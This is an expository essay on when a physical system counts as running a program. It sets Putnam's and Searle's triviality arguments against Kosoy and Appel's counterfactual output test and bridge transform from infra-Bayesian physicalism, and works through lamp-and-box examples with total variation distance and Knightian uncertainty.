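# Counterfactual tests of whether a program is running in the world

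## What it means to ask whether a program is running somewhere

A program is abstract, so it can be studied without building a machine. Most people would agree that a laptop can run a program and that a stone cannot, but the mathematical theory of computation has no rule for telling the two cases apart. That theory deals with computation in the abstract, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) treats its relation to physical systems as a separate problem, called implementation. Philosophers have proposed criteria for implementation since the 1960s. One recent proposal is a counterfactual test, under which a program is running in the world if the world would have looked different had the program's output been different. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel formalized this test in 2021 as part of infra-Bayesian physicalism, their mathematical theory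 of agents.

A sealed box with a lamp on top may or may not contain a machine that runs a certain program, P. The program checks whether 91 is a prime number by dividing it by 2, then by 3, and so on up to 9. If a division leaves no remainder, P stops and returns 0. If every division leaves a remainder, P returns 1. The lamp should light for a 1 and stay dark for a 0. It is dark now.

"Program" here means a procedure together with its input, so checking 91 and checking 97 are different programs even though they use the same instructions. Each program therefore has exactly one correct output, which arithmetic determines. P returns 0 because 91 is 7 times 13. The box's physical state at each moment includes the positions, voltages and temperatures of its parts. To say that P is present in the box, or equivalently that the box runs, realises or instantiates P, is to say that some relation holds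 between these physical states and the procedure.

The dark lamp does not settle whether the relation holds. The lamp would stay dark if a processor had worked through the divisions, but also if it were unwired and sitting above a heap of gravel. Opening the box is only of limited help, because an engineer who finds a circuit will measure voltages, and a voltage is not a remainder until somebody adopts a rule for reading it as one. Computer designers choose such a rule in advance. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, call it a decoding map and point out that brains, cells and insect colonies come without one. They also sketch a proof that a physical system able to act as a universal computer, one that can run any program supplied to it as data, can be viewed as performing infinitely many different computations. They consider only the starting states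 that encode one chosen program and read the rest of each state as that program's input. Under that reading, the system computes whatever the chosen program computes.

So if an investigator had found the box and could not consult its designer, they would need a criterion for deciding which readings count.

### Putnam's argument

The most permissive criterion is what philosophers call the simple mapping account, which goes back to early papers by Hilary Putnam. It holds that a physical system runs a program if someone can pair the system's states with the program's states so that the physical changes match the program's steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the account with a rock warming in the morning sun. The rock's temperature passes through T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If the first and third temperatures are read as 0 and the others as 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1.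 A NOT gate, a component that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, goes through the same sequence when its output feeds back into its input.

In 1988 Putnam used this permissiveness to argue against explaining minds by computation. He claimed to prove that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti, 2017, *What is a physical realization*). A finite automaton is a very simple formal model of a computer, consisting of a finite list of states and a rule that fixes which state follows which. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, which covers nearly everything. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07.

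Putnam's argument starts from the premise that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering it slightly. He divided a seven-minute period into one-minute stages and called the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute s1, the set for the second minute s2, and so on to s7. These sets do not overlap because no total state recurs. He then took an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, going through ABABABA in seven stages. He defined the rock as being in physical state a whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in physical state b whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6. If we pair a with A and b with B, the rock goes through the automaton's states in the right order. Putnam also argued that each state causes the next, which Chalmers disputes. The same construction would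 work for any other ordinary object and any other sequence of states.

The same applies to P. The first number above 1 that divides 91 is 7, so a run of P consists of six divisions and a halt, which makes seven stages. Suppose we fill the box with gravel and watch it for seven minutes. Under one pairing of the gravel's states with a program's stages, the gravel has run P, and under another it has run Q, a program that counts down from 6 and returns 0.

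| Minute | State of the gravel | Read as a run of P | Read as a run of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | divide by 2, remainder 1 | 6 |
| 2 | s2 | divide by 3, remainder 1 | 5 |
| 3 | s3 | divide by 4, remainder 3 | 4 |
| 4 | s4 | divide by 5, remainder 1 | 3 |
| 5 | s5 | divide by 6, remainder 1 | 2 |
| 6 | s6 | divide by 7, remainder 0 | 1 |
| 7 | s7 | halt, return 0 | halt, return 0 |

John Searle claimed in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (2002) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure. He first gave the paper as an address in 1990.

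Arguments of this kind are called triviality arguments. They show that if any mapping will do, then "this object runs that program" is true of almost every object and almost every program, and is therefore uninformative. This conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that any mapping will do. In the table, the person who filled in the third column did the computing by working out the divisions, and the gravel supplied only seven distinguishable minutes.

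It is harder to say which mappings to rule out. One might allow only natural states, which would exclude state a because it is an odd jumble of unrelated conditions. Chalmers doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states would rule out the right mappings, and the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. He objects instead that Putnam's mapping matches only a single actual run and leaves open what the rock would have done in other circumstances. A rival test has developed from this objection.

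Putnam's proof covers automata without inputs or outputs, as Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, so another way out is to require a program's output to appear in a specified physical place, here the lamp. This rules out gravel under a lit lamp. But gravel under a dark lamp still counts as running P, Q and every other program that returns 0, because the requirement constrains only the lamp, not the process inside the gravel. Putnam made the corresponding point about minds. If anything with the right outward behaviour also runs every inner procedure that could produce that behaviour, then a computational theory of mind reduces to behaviourism, the doctrine that mental states are just dispositions to behave.

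Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar, but he held that a physical state would still count as computational only relative to an observer who treated it as such. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) raise much the same objection to present-day accounts that tie computation to mechanisms. They argue that someone still has to choose which states to distinguish and where the system ends, and that the physical facts do not determine those choices. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) is more sympathetic to the computational view and blames accounts that allow arbitrary mappings. Such mappings are also the weak point in Putnam's proof.

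### Why anyone needs a criterion

Much of the interest in this question comes from computationalism, the view that having a mind, or existing as an agent, is a matter of which computations the physical world runs, regardless of what it runs them on. Putnam's original case for the view started from an analogy between programs, which can run on different hardware, and mental states such as pain, which seem to occur in creatures with very different bodies. Searle rejected the view, holding that a mind requires the causal powers of a brain or of something equivalent, and Bishop and Nasuto say that consciousness depends on a living body's metabolism and self-organisation.

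Computationalists disagree about what has to match. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) distinguish a version in which only the outputs for each input have to match from one in which the method must match too. Bubble sort and merge sort put a list in the same order by different steps, so they count as different only under the second version.

A computationalist cannot accept Putnam's result. If running the right computation is enough for a mind, and every rock runs every computation, then rocks have minds like ours. Shagrir adds that each human brain would also run every other mind's program, and so should contain all possible minds at once.

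A criterion for whether a program is running would also be useful for a reason that has little to do with consciousness. Physics describes the universe from outside, in terms of particles and fields, and such a description could be complete without stating where in it the reader is. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that the laws of physics are not enough by themselves to predict what a camera will register when it turns two degrees to the right. Predicting this also requires a translation from fields to camera images, which is extremely complicated even though the laws are simple. Kosoy instead proposes that an agent that knows its own source code search the described universe for places where that code is running. The agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there.

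This plan would fail under the simple mapping account. That account implies that every stone runs the agent's code on every possible input, because the code with a different input is just another program. Every description of the universe would then predict every observation, so no observation could count against any description.

### Changing the input, an inner state or the output

Putnam's mapping describes what actually happened. The stricter criteria add a condition about what would have happened if something had been changed, and they differ in what is changed.

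Now suppose the box holds a real circuit that carries out the divisions. If someone had entered 97 instead of 91, the circuit, unlike gravel, would have returned 1 and lit the lamp, because no number from 2 to 9 divides 97.

Somebody could also change the circuit's memory partway through. At the sixth stage the memory holds a 0, the remainder when 91 is divided by 7. If somebody changed that 0 to a 1, the circuit would carry on to 8 and 9, get remainders of 3 and 1, and light the lamp. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses changes like these, to inputs and to inner states, to explain what it is to run a program. Its account requires the physical system and the program to respond to corresponding changes in corresponding ways.

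Both suppositions are ordinary counterfactuals, like "if somebody had unplugged the lamp, it would be dark". To assess one, we imagine changing a single fact about the actual world and work out what follows by the laws of nature. Both changes could have happened, since somebody could have typed 97 and a stray particle could have flipped the 0 in memory.

Now suppose instead that P had returned 1. This supposition contradicts arithmetic. P is the procedure applied to 91, so it could return 1 only if dividing 91 by 7 left a remainder. Changing the input would not help, because the procedure applied to another number is a different program. The supposition differs from the case of the flipped 0, in which a stray particle makes the lamp light by mistake. In that case the machine gives the wrong output for 91, but P's correct output does not change.

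Philosophers call such a supposition a logical counterfactual, or a counterpossible. The usual way to assess a "what if" is to change a fact that could have been otherwise, but here there is no such fact. In classical logic, every statement also follows from a contradiction, so we can prove both "if P had returned 1, the lamp would be lit" and "if P had returned 1, the lamp would be dark".

One reason to use this awkward question instead of the other two is that nobody has to say in advance which part of the box holds the input or which wire carries the remainder. As Kosoy put it informally to Filan, the universe runs a computation when the counterfactuals for the computation's different outputs look different in the physical world. This test uses a belief about how physical events relate to P's output, for example that the lamp will match whatever P returns, instead of a pairing of physical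 states with the steps of P. To avoid the contradiction, Kosoy starts from the position of someone who does not yet know what P returns and can therefore suppose each of the two outputs in turn. Whether this makes sense of the question is disputed, but it does make the question calculable, with the help of two pieces of mathematics.

### Uncertainty without weights, and distance between distributions

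The lamp could instead be unreliable, lighting with probability 0.9 if P returns 1 and, because of a stray current, with probability 0.2 if P returns 0. An observer knows all this about the box but has not worked out what P returns. What probability should she assign to the lamp being lit?

She could give each output a weight of one half and get a probability of 0.55. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, she assigns no weights. She keeps both probability distributions and concludes only that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.9. (Kosoy's theory uses convex sets, which contain every mixture of their members, so the set also includes the values in between, and none is favored over the others.) When she has to act, she judges each option by its worst case. If a bet pays one euro when the lamp is lit, its expected payout in the worst case is 20 cents, so she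 would refuse to pay 30 cents for it, while someone who had settled on 0.55 would accept.

Filan asked Kosoy what would be lost by simply averaging over the set, which would seem less needlessly cautious. Kosoy answered that averaging produces a single distribution again, and that an agent with a single distribution may have no guarantee if reality does not fit it. They discussed the example of a long series of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern the agent could learn, while the agent has no idea about the odd-numbered ones. If the agent treats the odd bits as tosses of a fair coin when two thirds of them are actually zeros, the mismatch can also spoil its learning about the even bits. If it holds a set of distributions that includes the true one, it is guaranteed at least the worst-case expected value.

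The observer can also use the set to suppose an output. To suppose that P returns 1, she discards every distribution that assigns any probability to P returning 0. In the example, the lamp is then lit with probability 0.9. If she instead supposes that P returns 0, the lamp is lit with probability 0.2. She can do this without having to imagine that 91 is prime while knowing that it is not.

What remains is to measure how different the world looks under the two suppositions, and total variation distance does this. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes, take the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome, add these up to get the overlap, and subtract the overlap from 1:

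d(p, q) = 1 − Σ min(p(x), q(x))

For the unreliable lamp the calculation is short.

| Outcome | If P returns 1 | If P returns 0 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lamp dark | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The two distributions have an overlap of 0.3 and a distance of 0.7. The distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, here the event that the lamp is lit. With perfect wiring, the lamp would be certain to light in one case and certain to stay dark in the other, so the overlap would be 0 and the distance 1. Kosoy counts a program as certainly running when the distributions don't overlap, and uses the size of the overlap to set the probability in intermediate cases. If the distributions are identical, the observer has no grounds for saying that the program is running. The lamp on the box of gravel stays dark whichever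 output the observer supposes, so the distance is 0, although under Putnam's mapping the same gravel ran P from start to finish.

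## The output test for a single program

The output test checks whether the world would look different if a program's output were different. The box of gravel and the perfectly wired box are its two easy cases, and most real devices fall between them. In her 2022 interview with Filan, Kosoy first said that the universe is not running a program if the world looks the same under both outputs, then corrected herself to say that one cannot be sure that it is. The correction matters because the test gives only a lower limit on the probability that a program is present.

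### How to suppose an output

Consider a box with a stronger stray current than before. If P returns 1, the lamp lights with probability 0.9. If P returns 0, it lights with probability 0.3. The observer knows both figures but has not worked out what P returns. Writing q for the probability that P returns 1, her belief about P and the lamp together would look like this:

| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark |
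|---|---|---|
| P returns 1 | 0.9q | 0.1q |
| P returns 0 | 0.3(1 − q) | 0.7(1 − q) |

Under Knightian uncertainty, an observer's belief is the set of all the distributions that result as q runs from 0 to 1. If she used ordinary probability, she would instead pick one value of q.

As before, the observer supposes an output by discarding every distribution that gives the other output any probability. Supposing that P returns 1 leaves only the distribution with q = 1, and supposing that P returns 0 leaves only the one with q = 0. Kosoy described this to Filan as taking the logical conjunction of the observer's belief and the statement "P returns 1", then examining the result.

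The figures 0.9 and 0.3 come from the observer's hypothesis about the box, not from the test. Filan asked how much work it takes to specify a link between a program's output and the physical world, and whether somebody has to say which physical situations count as which programs. Kosoy answered that an agent starts with a wide range of hypotheses, which make this link in different ways or not at all, and narrows them down using evidence. Her example was a person who runs a calculation on a computer. The person does not know the answer or what number will appear on the screen, but knows that the two will match.

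The output test therefore shows which programs are running if a given hypothesis is true, so an engineer who is wrong about the wiring will get a wrong answer.

### The lamp calculation

For each state of the lamp, take the smaller of its two probabilities.

| Outcome | If P returns 1 | If P returns 0 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lamp dark | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

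The overlap is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the total variation distance is 0.6. Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.6 turns this distance into a statement about the program. Write φ₁ for the distribution over physical outcomes if the program returns 1 and φ₀ for the distribution if it returns 0. When the observer has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output,

highest probability that the program is absent = 1 − d(φ₀, φ₁)

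For the lamp this is 0.4, so P is present with probability at least 0.6.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* proves Proposition 2.5, which explains why a distance between two distributions can also be a probability that something is running. The proposition splits each distribution into a part that both share and a remainder. In the lamp's case, the shared part is 0.3 for lit and 0.1 for dark. The remaining 0.6 is all on lit if P returns 1 and all on dark if P returns 0.

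We could build a box that works this way. A randomizer makes it ignore P with probability 0.4 and run P with probability 0.6. When it ignores P, it lights the lamp three times out of four, because the common part is split 0.3 to 0.1. When it runs P, it shows the output correctly. If P returns 1, the lamp is lit with probability 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 = 0.9. If P returns 0, the lamp can be lit only when the box ignores P, so the probability is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. These are the probabilities we started with.

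Proposition 2.5 also states that no such box could run P less often and still produce them. When a box does not run P, its lamp cannot depend on P's output, so the whole difference between 0.9 and 0.3 must come from the times when it does. If the box runs P with probability r, those times can add at most r to the difference, so r must be at least 0.6.

The same calculation works for other boxes.

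| Box | Lit if P returns 1 | Lit if P returns 0 | Distance | P is present with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect wiring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed wiring | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stray current | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | at least 0.6 |
| Gravel under a dark lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | at least 0 |
| Gravel under a lamp that flickers at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | at least 0 |

The box with reversed wiring lights its lamp for a 0 and leaves it dark for a 1, but it gets the same test result as the perfectly wired box. The test requires only that the two suppositions lead to different physical outcomes, so nobody has to decide beforehand that a lit lamp means 1. The flickering lamp is unpredictable, but its flickering has nothing to do with P, so it isn't evidence that P is running.

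### Why the result is a lower bound

A second box always runs P and stores the output in its memory, but the connection between the memory and the lamp is faulty. The lamp lights with probability 0.9 when the memory holds a 1 and with probability 0.3 when it holds a 0. Someone who can see only the lamp cannot tell this box from the one with the randomizer, which runs P only 60 percent of the time. The strongest conclusion the lamp's behaviour supports is that the box runs P with probability at least 0.6, which is true of both boxes.

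A more detailed description would distinguish the two boxes. Suppose the observer's hypothesis covers the second box's memory as well as its lamp. The memory is certain to hold a 1 if P returns 1 and a 0 if P returns 0, so the two distributions no longer have any outcome in common, and the distance between them rises from 0.6 to 1. Adding the randomizer's setting to the description of the first box would leave the distance at 0.6, because that box behaves identically under both suppositions whenever it ignores P.

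The distance is the largest difference in the probability of any one event. Adding detail can never reduce it, because every event in the coarse description, such as "the lamp is lit", is still an event in the finer one.

Even a distance of 0 can turn into a distance of 1. Imagine a box that runs P, then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to use normal or reversed wiring for the lamp. The lamp is lit with probability 0.5 whatever P returns, so an observer who describes only the lamp gets a distance of 0. If she describes the coin too, the possible outcomes are as follows:

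| | Possible outcomes, each with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|
| P returns 1 | normal wiring and lit; reversed wiring and dark |
| P returns 0 | normal wiring and dark; reversed wiring and lit |

The two rows have nothing in common, so P is certainly present. Neither the lamp nor the coin alone carries any information about P's output, but together they determine it.

This is why Kosoy had to correct herself about the case where the two descriptions are identical. A distance of 0 means that the hypothesis, at its current level of detail, gives no reason to think the program is running. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later application of the theory, makes a similar point about agents. According to the paper, the highest probability that a given computation is present is always 1, because one can always extend the description of the world to include something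 that runs it. The informative quantity is the highest probability that the computation is absent.

For the lamp with the stray current, the highest probability that the program is present is 1, and the highest probability that it is absent is 0.4. These can add up to 1.4 because each is a maximum over a set of distributions, and different distributions in the set give the two maxima. Kosoy and Appel's original theory never allows certainty that a program is absent, but a later version removes this restriction.

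### Why ordinary probability does not work

According to Kosoy, the test works only if the observer doesn't choose a value for q. If she said that P returns 1 with probability one half, or used some better estimate, the result would be, more or less, that every program is always running. The reason depends on what the formal definition means by "absent".

The definition labels each combination of an output and a physical state. For a program with two possible outputs, there are three labels. "Fixed at 0" and "fixed at 1" mean that the physical facts settle the output, so the program is present. "Open" means that the physical facts are compatible with either output, so the program is absent. The observer then distributes probability over the labelled combinations. Wherever the label is "open", changing the output without changing anything physical must give a combination that her original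 belief allows.

In particular, she can change every output to 0 and drop whatever carries the label "fixed at 1", since that part contradicts the change. What remains must be compatible with her original belief. The same must hold when she changes every output to 1 and drops whatever carries the label "fixed at 0". Dropping a part leaves probabilities that add up to less than 1. The theory permits such incomplete distributions, and whenever a belief includes a distribution it also includes every smaller one. (The bridge transform, which is the general form of this rule, applies the condition to many programs at once.)

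For the lamp with the stray current, this condition gives the result of Proposition 2.6. Suppose the observer labels part of the probability that the lamp is lit as "open". After she changes the outputs to 0, this part must fit a belief in which the lamp is lit with probability at most 0.3 when P returns 0, so the part can be at most 0.3. Similarly, changing the outputs to 1 means she can label at most 0.1 of the probability that the lamp is dark as "open". The total labeled "open" is therefore at most 0.4, and the box with the randomizer shows that she can reach this limit.

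Now replace the Knightian observer with one who uses ordinary probability, and give her the box of gravel. She thinks that P returns 1 with probability p, and she knows that the gravel and the lamp have nothing to do with P. If she changes every output to 0, the part labelled "open" now says that P returns 0. Her belief gives that output a probability of only 1 − p, so the open part cannot be larger than 1 − p. If she changes every output to 1, the open part cannot be larger than p. The highest probability that P is absent is therefore the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is a calculation from the definition, and it gives the following values for the same box of gravel:

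| Observer's belief about P | Highest probability that P is absent | P is present with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Knightian uncertainty | 1 | at least 0 |
| Returns 1 with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | at least 0.5 |
| Returns 1 with probability 0.1 | 0.1 | at least 0.9 |
| Certainly returns 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gravel is the same in every row, but the more confident the observer becomes about a piece of arithmetic, the more strongly the test indicates that the gravel is running P. An observer who knows the answer has to conclude that P is certainly present, the same absurd result that Putnam's mapping gave.

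The middle rows are actually generous to ordinary probability, because the observer can reach those values only with incomplete distributions. Let a be the probability labelled "fixed at 0", b the probability labelled "fixed at 1" and c the probability labelled "open". Changing every output to 0 leaves a and c, and changing every output to 1 leaves b and c, so the condition requires

a + c ≤ 1 − p

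b + c ≤ p

Adding the two lines gives a + b + 2c ≤ 1. In a complete distribution a + b + c = 1, so c must be 0. An observer who considers only complete distributions is therefore certain that P is present, whatever value she chose for p. The argument doesn't depend on the lamp or the gravel, so it applies to any box. The conclusion doesn't follow for a Knightian observer, because her set includes a distribution in which P certainly returns 0 and another in which it certainly returns 1. Both limits are then 1 instead of 1 − p and p, and for the gravel c can be as large as 1.

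A defender of ordinary probability could object that the definition is at fault. Someone who believes that P returns 1 with probability one half can condition on each output as usual, by discarding the other output and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Comparing the two results then gives her a distance of 0.6 for the lamp with the stray current and 0 for the gravel, the same as the Knightian observer gets. This is correct as long as p is neither 0 nor 1. Kosoy's procedure restricts the belief without rescaling it, which produces the factors p and 1 − p.

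But conditioning fails as soon as the observer knows what P returns. If p is 0, conditioning on P returning 1 would require dividing by zero. The observer can quickly learn the output of a program as short as P, since anyone can check that 91 is 7 times 13.

Knightian uncertainty helps only while the observer keeps both outputs in her set. If she does the division and then removes every distribution in which P returns 1, she has nothing left to compare, and the gravel again passes the test for running P. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which presents the later version of the theory, gives a minimal example in which the world has only one possible physical state, so nothing physical can depend on anything. The revised rule finds no connection between the program and the world when the program's output is completely uncertain, but counts the program as present in the same world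 when the output is certain.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats this as a requirement on beliefs. A hypothesis can include certainty that 7 × 9 is 63 only if something in the world computes 7 × 9. This is reasonable if the hypothesis describes the whole universe, including the person who holds it. Somebody who has worked out that 91 is not prime has a brain, and perhaps a sheet of paper, whose state depends on the answer. P's output has left a physical trace, which the test correctly detects. The requirement is harder to accept for a hypothesis that describes only the box. The observer's knowledge came from outside the box, and using it inside the hypothesis makes the gravel appear to run a program that only she has worked through. To test the box by itself, she has to use a belief that leaves P's output undecided, even if she knows what it is.

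## The general rule for many programs at once

Comparing two distributions is enough for one program with two possible outputs, but a program may have more than two outputs, and a lamp may depend on several programs together. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform covers these cases. It takes a hypothesis about how programs and physics are related and computes which facts about the programs the physical world determines, and with what probability.

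### Computational universes and physical states

Suppose P checks whether 91 is prime, as before, and Q now applies the same procedure to 97. Each returns 0 or 1, so there are four possible combinations of outputs: 00, 01, 10 and 11, with P's output written first. Each combination is a computational universe, and Γ is the set of all of them. The correct one is 01, because 91 is not prime and 97 is. Γ includes the other three so that the observer can suppose that an output is different. The set grows quickly with the number of programs, and ten programs with two possible outputs each give 1,024 computational universes.

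A second set, Φ, contains the possible states of the physical world. Kosoy told Filan in episode 14 of AXRP (2022) that each hypothesis can have its own Φ. One hypothesis could describe the box by its lamp, so that Φ contains only "lit" and "dark", while another could describe it by the positions of its atoms. A state can also be a complete history of the universe across space and time.

A hypothesis, written Θ, is a joint belief about both sets. It consists of distributions over pairs of a computational universe and a physical state, such as (01, dark). As before, Θ also includes every smaller, incomplete version of each distribution. Kosoy stressed to Filan that the two halves of the pair have to be related, since otherwise the physical state could never indicate that a program was running.

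Some programs never halt, and no general method can identify all of them, a limit known as the halting problem. Computational universes assign an output even to these programs. Kosoy said on AXRP that she and Appel first thought about this problem, then realised they could ignore it. A program that never halts never produces evidence about its output, so the observer remains uncertain about an output that doesn't exist. We can read the output assigned to such a program as a conditional, such as "if it halts, it returns 0". Filan's example was a program that checks the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Kosoy replied that no single program would settle the conjecture, since a program can only check finite approximations to it.

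Oddly, under this treatment the test gives no reason to call an endlessly looping program present in a computer that is carrying out its steps, because nothing physical ever depends on the program's output. But "run the loop for 1,000 steps and return the first bit of memory" is a different program that does halt, and it can be present in the same computer.

### Sets that the physical world cannot tell apart

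The general rule introduces a set, α, of the computational universes that the physical facts leave open. A program is present if it has the same output in every member of α. For example, if α is {00, 01}, the physical world fixes P's output at 0 but leaves Q's open, so P is present and Q is absent.

| α | What the physical world fixes | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {01} | P returns 0 and Q returns 1 | present | present |
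| {00, 01} | P returns 0 | present | absent |
| {01, 10} | P and Q return different outputs | absent | absent |
| {00, 01, 10} | P and Q do not both return 1 | absent | absent |
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | nothing | absent | absent |

Four computational universes form 15 non-empty sets. We can describe nine of these completely by stating separately for each program whether it is fixed at 0, fixed at 1 or open. The other six, which include {01, 10} and {00, 01, 10}, express a fact about the two programs together. The theory uses sets of computational universes because a list of the running programs would leave such facts out.

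### The definition of the bridge transform

The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), consists of distributions over triples (y, α, x). Here y is the true computational universe, α is the set that the physical facts leave open, and x is the physical state. By Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.1, a distribution θ over these triples belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. θ gives probability only to triples in which y ∈ α.
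2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr(χ(s∗θ)) ∈ Θ.

The first condition means that the physical facts can never rule out the true outputs.

The second condition describes a swap in three steps. The function s maps each computational universe to its replacement, and s∗ applies this map to each triple, turning (y, α, x) into (s(y), α, x) and leaving α and the physical state x unchanged. Next, χ discards every triple whose new computational universe lies outside its α. Finally, pr drops α from the remaining triples, which leaves an ordinary distribution over pairs. The original hypothesis must already contain this distribution.

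The rule is easiest to understand when θ puts all its probability on a single triple. If s replaces y with something outside α, the swap discards everything, leaving the empty distribution, which always belongs to Θ. If s replaces y with another member of α, then Θ must contain a distribution that puts all its probability on that member together with the same physical state x. So every member of α must be a computational universe that could have been the true one without any physical difference.

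When θ spreads its probability over several triples, the condition also limits how much probability each α can have. These limits produce the figure of 0.4 for the lamp with the stray current, which lights with probability 0.9 if P returns 1 and 0.3 if P returns 0. With P as the only program, Γ is {0, 1}, and P is absent when α is {0, 1}. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* shows how to construct a distribution that makes P absent as often as possible. For the lamp, it is the following:

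| y | α | Lamp | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1} | lit | 0.3 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | dark | 0.1 |
| 0 | {0} | dark | 0.6 |

The true output is 0 in every row, so the first condition holds. For the second, we only need to check what s does to 0. If s leaves it at 0, the lamp is lit with probability 0.3 and dark with probability 0.7, as the hypothesis specifies for an output of 0. If s changes it to 1, the last row disappears, because 1 is not in {0}. The remaining rows give 0.3 for lit and 0.1 for dark. Neither exceeds the corresponding probability in the hypothesis for an output of 1, which is 0.9 for lit and 0.1 for dark, so what remains is bounded by a distribution in Θ and therefore belongs to Θ. Both conditions hold, and P is absent with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

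No other distribution does better, because the earlier limits of 0.3 and 0.1, found by changing every output to 0 and then to 1, still apply.

### A lamp that compares two programs

Now suppose the lamp lights if P and Q return the same output and stays dark otherwise. The observer knows this but is completely uncertain about both outputs.

If the lamp is lit, α can be {00, 11}. We can check this by putting all the probability on the triple (00, {00, 11}, lit) and trying each possible replacement for 00.

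| 00 becomes | In {00, 11}? | What remains | In the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | yes | (00, lit) | yes |
| 11 | yes | (11, lit) | yes |
| 01 | no | nothing | yes |
| 10 | no | nothing | yes |

A larger set would fail because, if α also contained 01, the third replacement would leave (01, lit), and under the hypothesis the lamp cannot be lit when P and Q return different outputs. The largest possible set is therefore {00, 11} for a lit lamp and, by the same reasoning, {01, 10} for a dark one. The transform also contains smaller sets, so the largest sets describe the least that the physical world must fix, just as 0.6 was the lowest probability that P was present.

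In fact P returns 0 and Q returns 1, so the lamp is dark. The set {01, 10} contains both outputs for P and both outputs for Q, so neither program has to be present. The physical world does determine that their outputs differ. We could add a third program, E, that compares the two outputs and returns 1 if they are the same. E returns 0 in both members of the set, so E is present. By Proposition 2.15, also proved in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I*, adding E does not affect the result for P and Q, because their outputs already determine E's.

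A comparison can be present without the things it compares, strange as that may seem. A box could produce this lamp by running P and Q, comparing the results and then erasing them. P, Q and the comparison would then all be present under a hypothesis that described the box's memory before the erasure.

### Asking about P alone

Someone who is interested only in P will get different answers from this lamp depending on what they do with Q.

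One option is to hold Q's output fixed by treating it as part of the physical state. With Q fixed at 1, the lamp is lit if P returns 1 and dark if P returns 0. The two distributions don't overlap, so their distance is 1 and P is certainly present. Fixing Q at 0 swaps lit and dark but gives the same result.

They could also leave Q out. The lamp may then be lit or dark whatever P returns, because the observer is completely uncertain about Q. The lamp's state can stay the same when P's output changes, so P can be absent with probability 1.

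We can also treat both P and Q as programs, find α, and only then use Q's output. The dark lamp gives {01, 10}. Keeping only the members in which Q has its true output, 1, leaves {01}, and P is present.

| Treatment of Q | α for a dark lamp | Is P present? |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Q as a program | {01, 10} | not necessarily |
| Treat Q as a program, then keep only its true output | {01} | yes |
| Treat Q's output as part of the physical state | {0}, for P alone | yes |
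| Leave Q out | {0, 1}, for P alone | not necessarily |

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy (2021) proves a general relation between the last three treatments (Proposition 2.16). Treating Q's output as physical always gives at least as much information about P as leaving Q out, and using Q's output after finding α gives at least as much as treating it as physical.

The proposition orders the answers but doesn't determine which one is right about whether the box runs P. Holding Q fixed is reasonable if Q's output is recorded somewhere in the world, for example on a second lamp. Then the hypothesis should include the second lamp, and α will be {01} without any further choice. If there is no such record, holding Q fixed adds information to the physical description that isn't in the box. Somebody who knows that 97 is prime can read P's output off the lamp, but they are supplying part of the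 information themselves. Using the full set {01, 10} avoids this problem because it adds nothing to what the lamp fixes.

### Programs that are partly present

A program with more than two outputs can be partly present. Let T be the program that returns the remainder when 91 is divided by 3, which can be 0, 1 or 2. A lamp lights if T returns 0 and stays dark otherwise. The remainder is 1, so the lamp is dark. The physical world rules out 0 but does not distinguish between 1 and 2, so the largest possible α is {1, 2}. T is not present, because this set contains two outputs, but it is partly present, because the set is smaller than {0, 1, 2}.

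If the remainder had been 0, the lamp would have been lit, α would have been {0}, and T would have been fully present. So whether a program is present can depend on its own output. It can also depend on another program's output. Suppose a lamp lights if and only if P and Q both return 1. A lit lamp would give {11}, and both programs would be present. But P returns 0, so the lamp is dark. This rules out only the case where both return 1, so the largest possible set is {00, 01, 10}.

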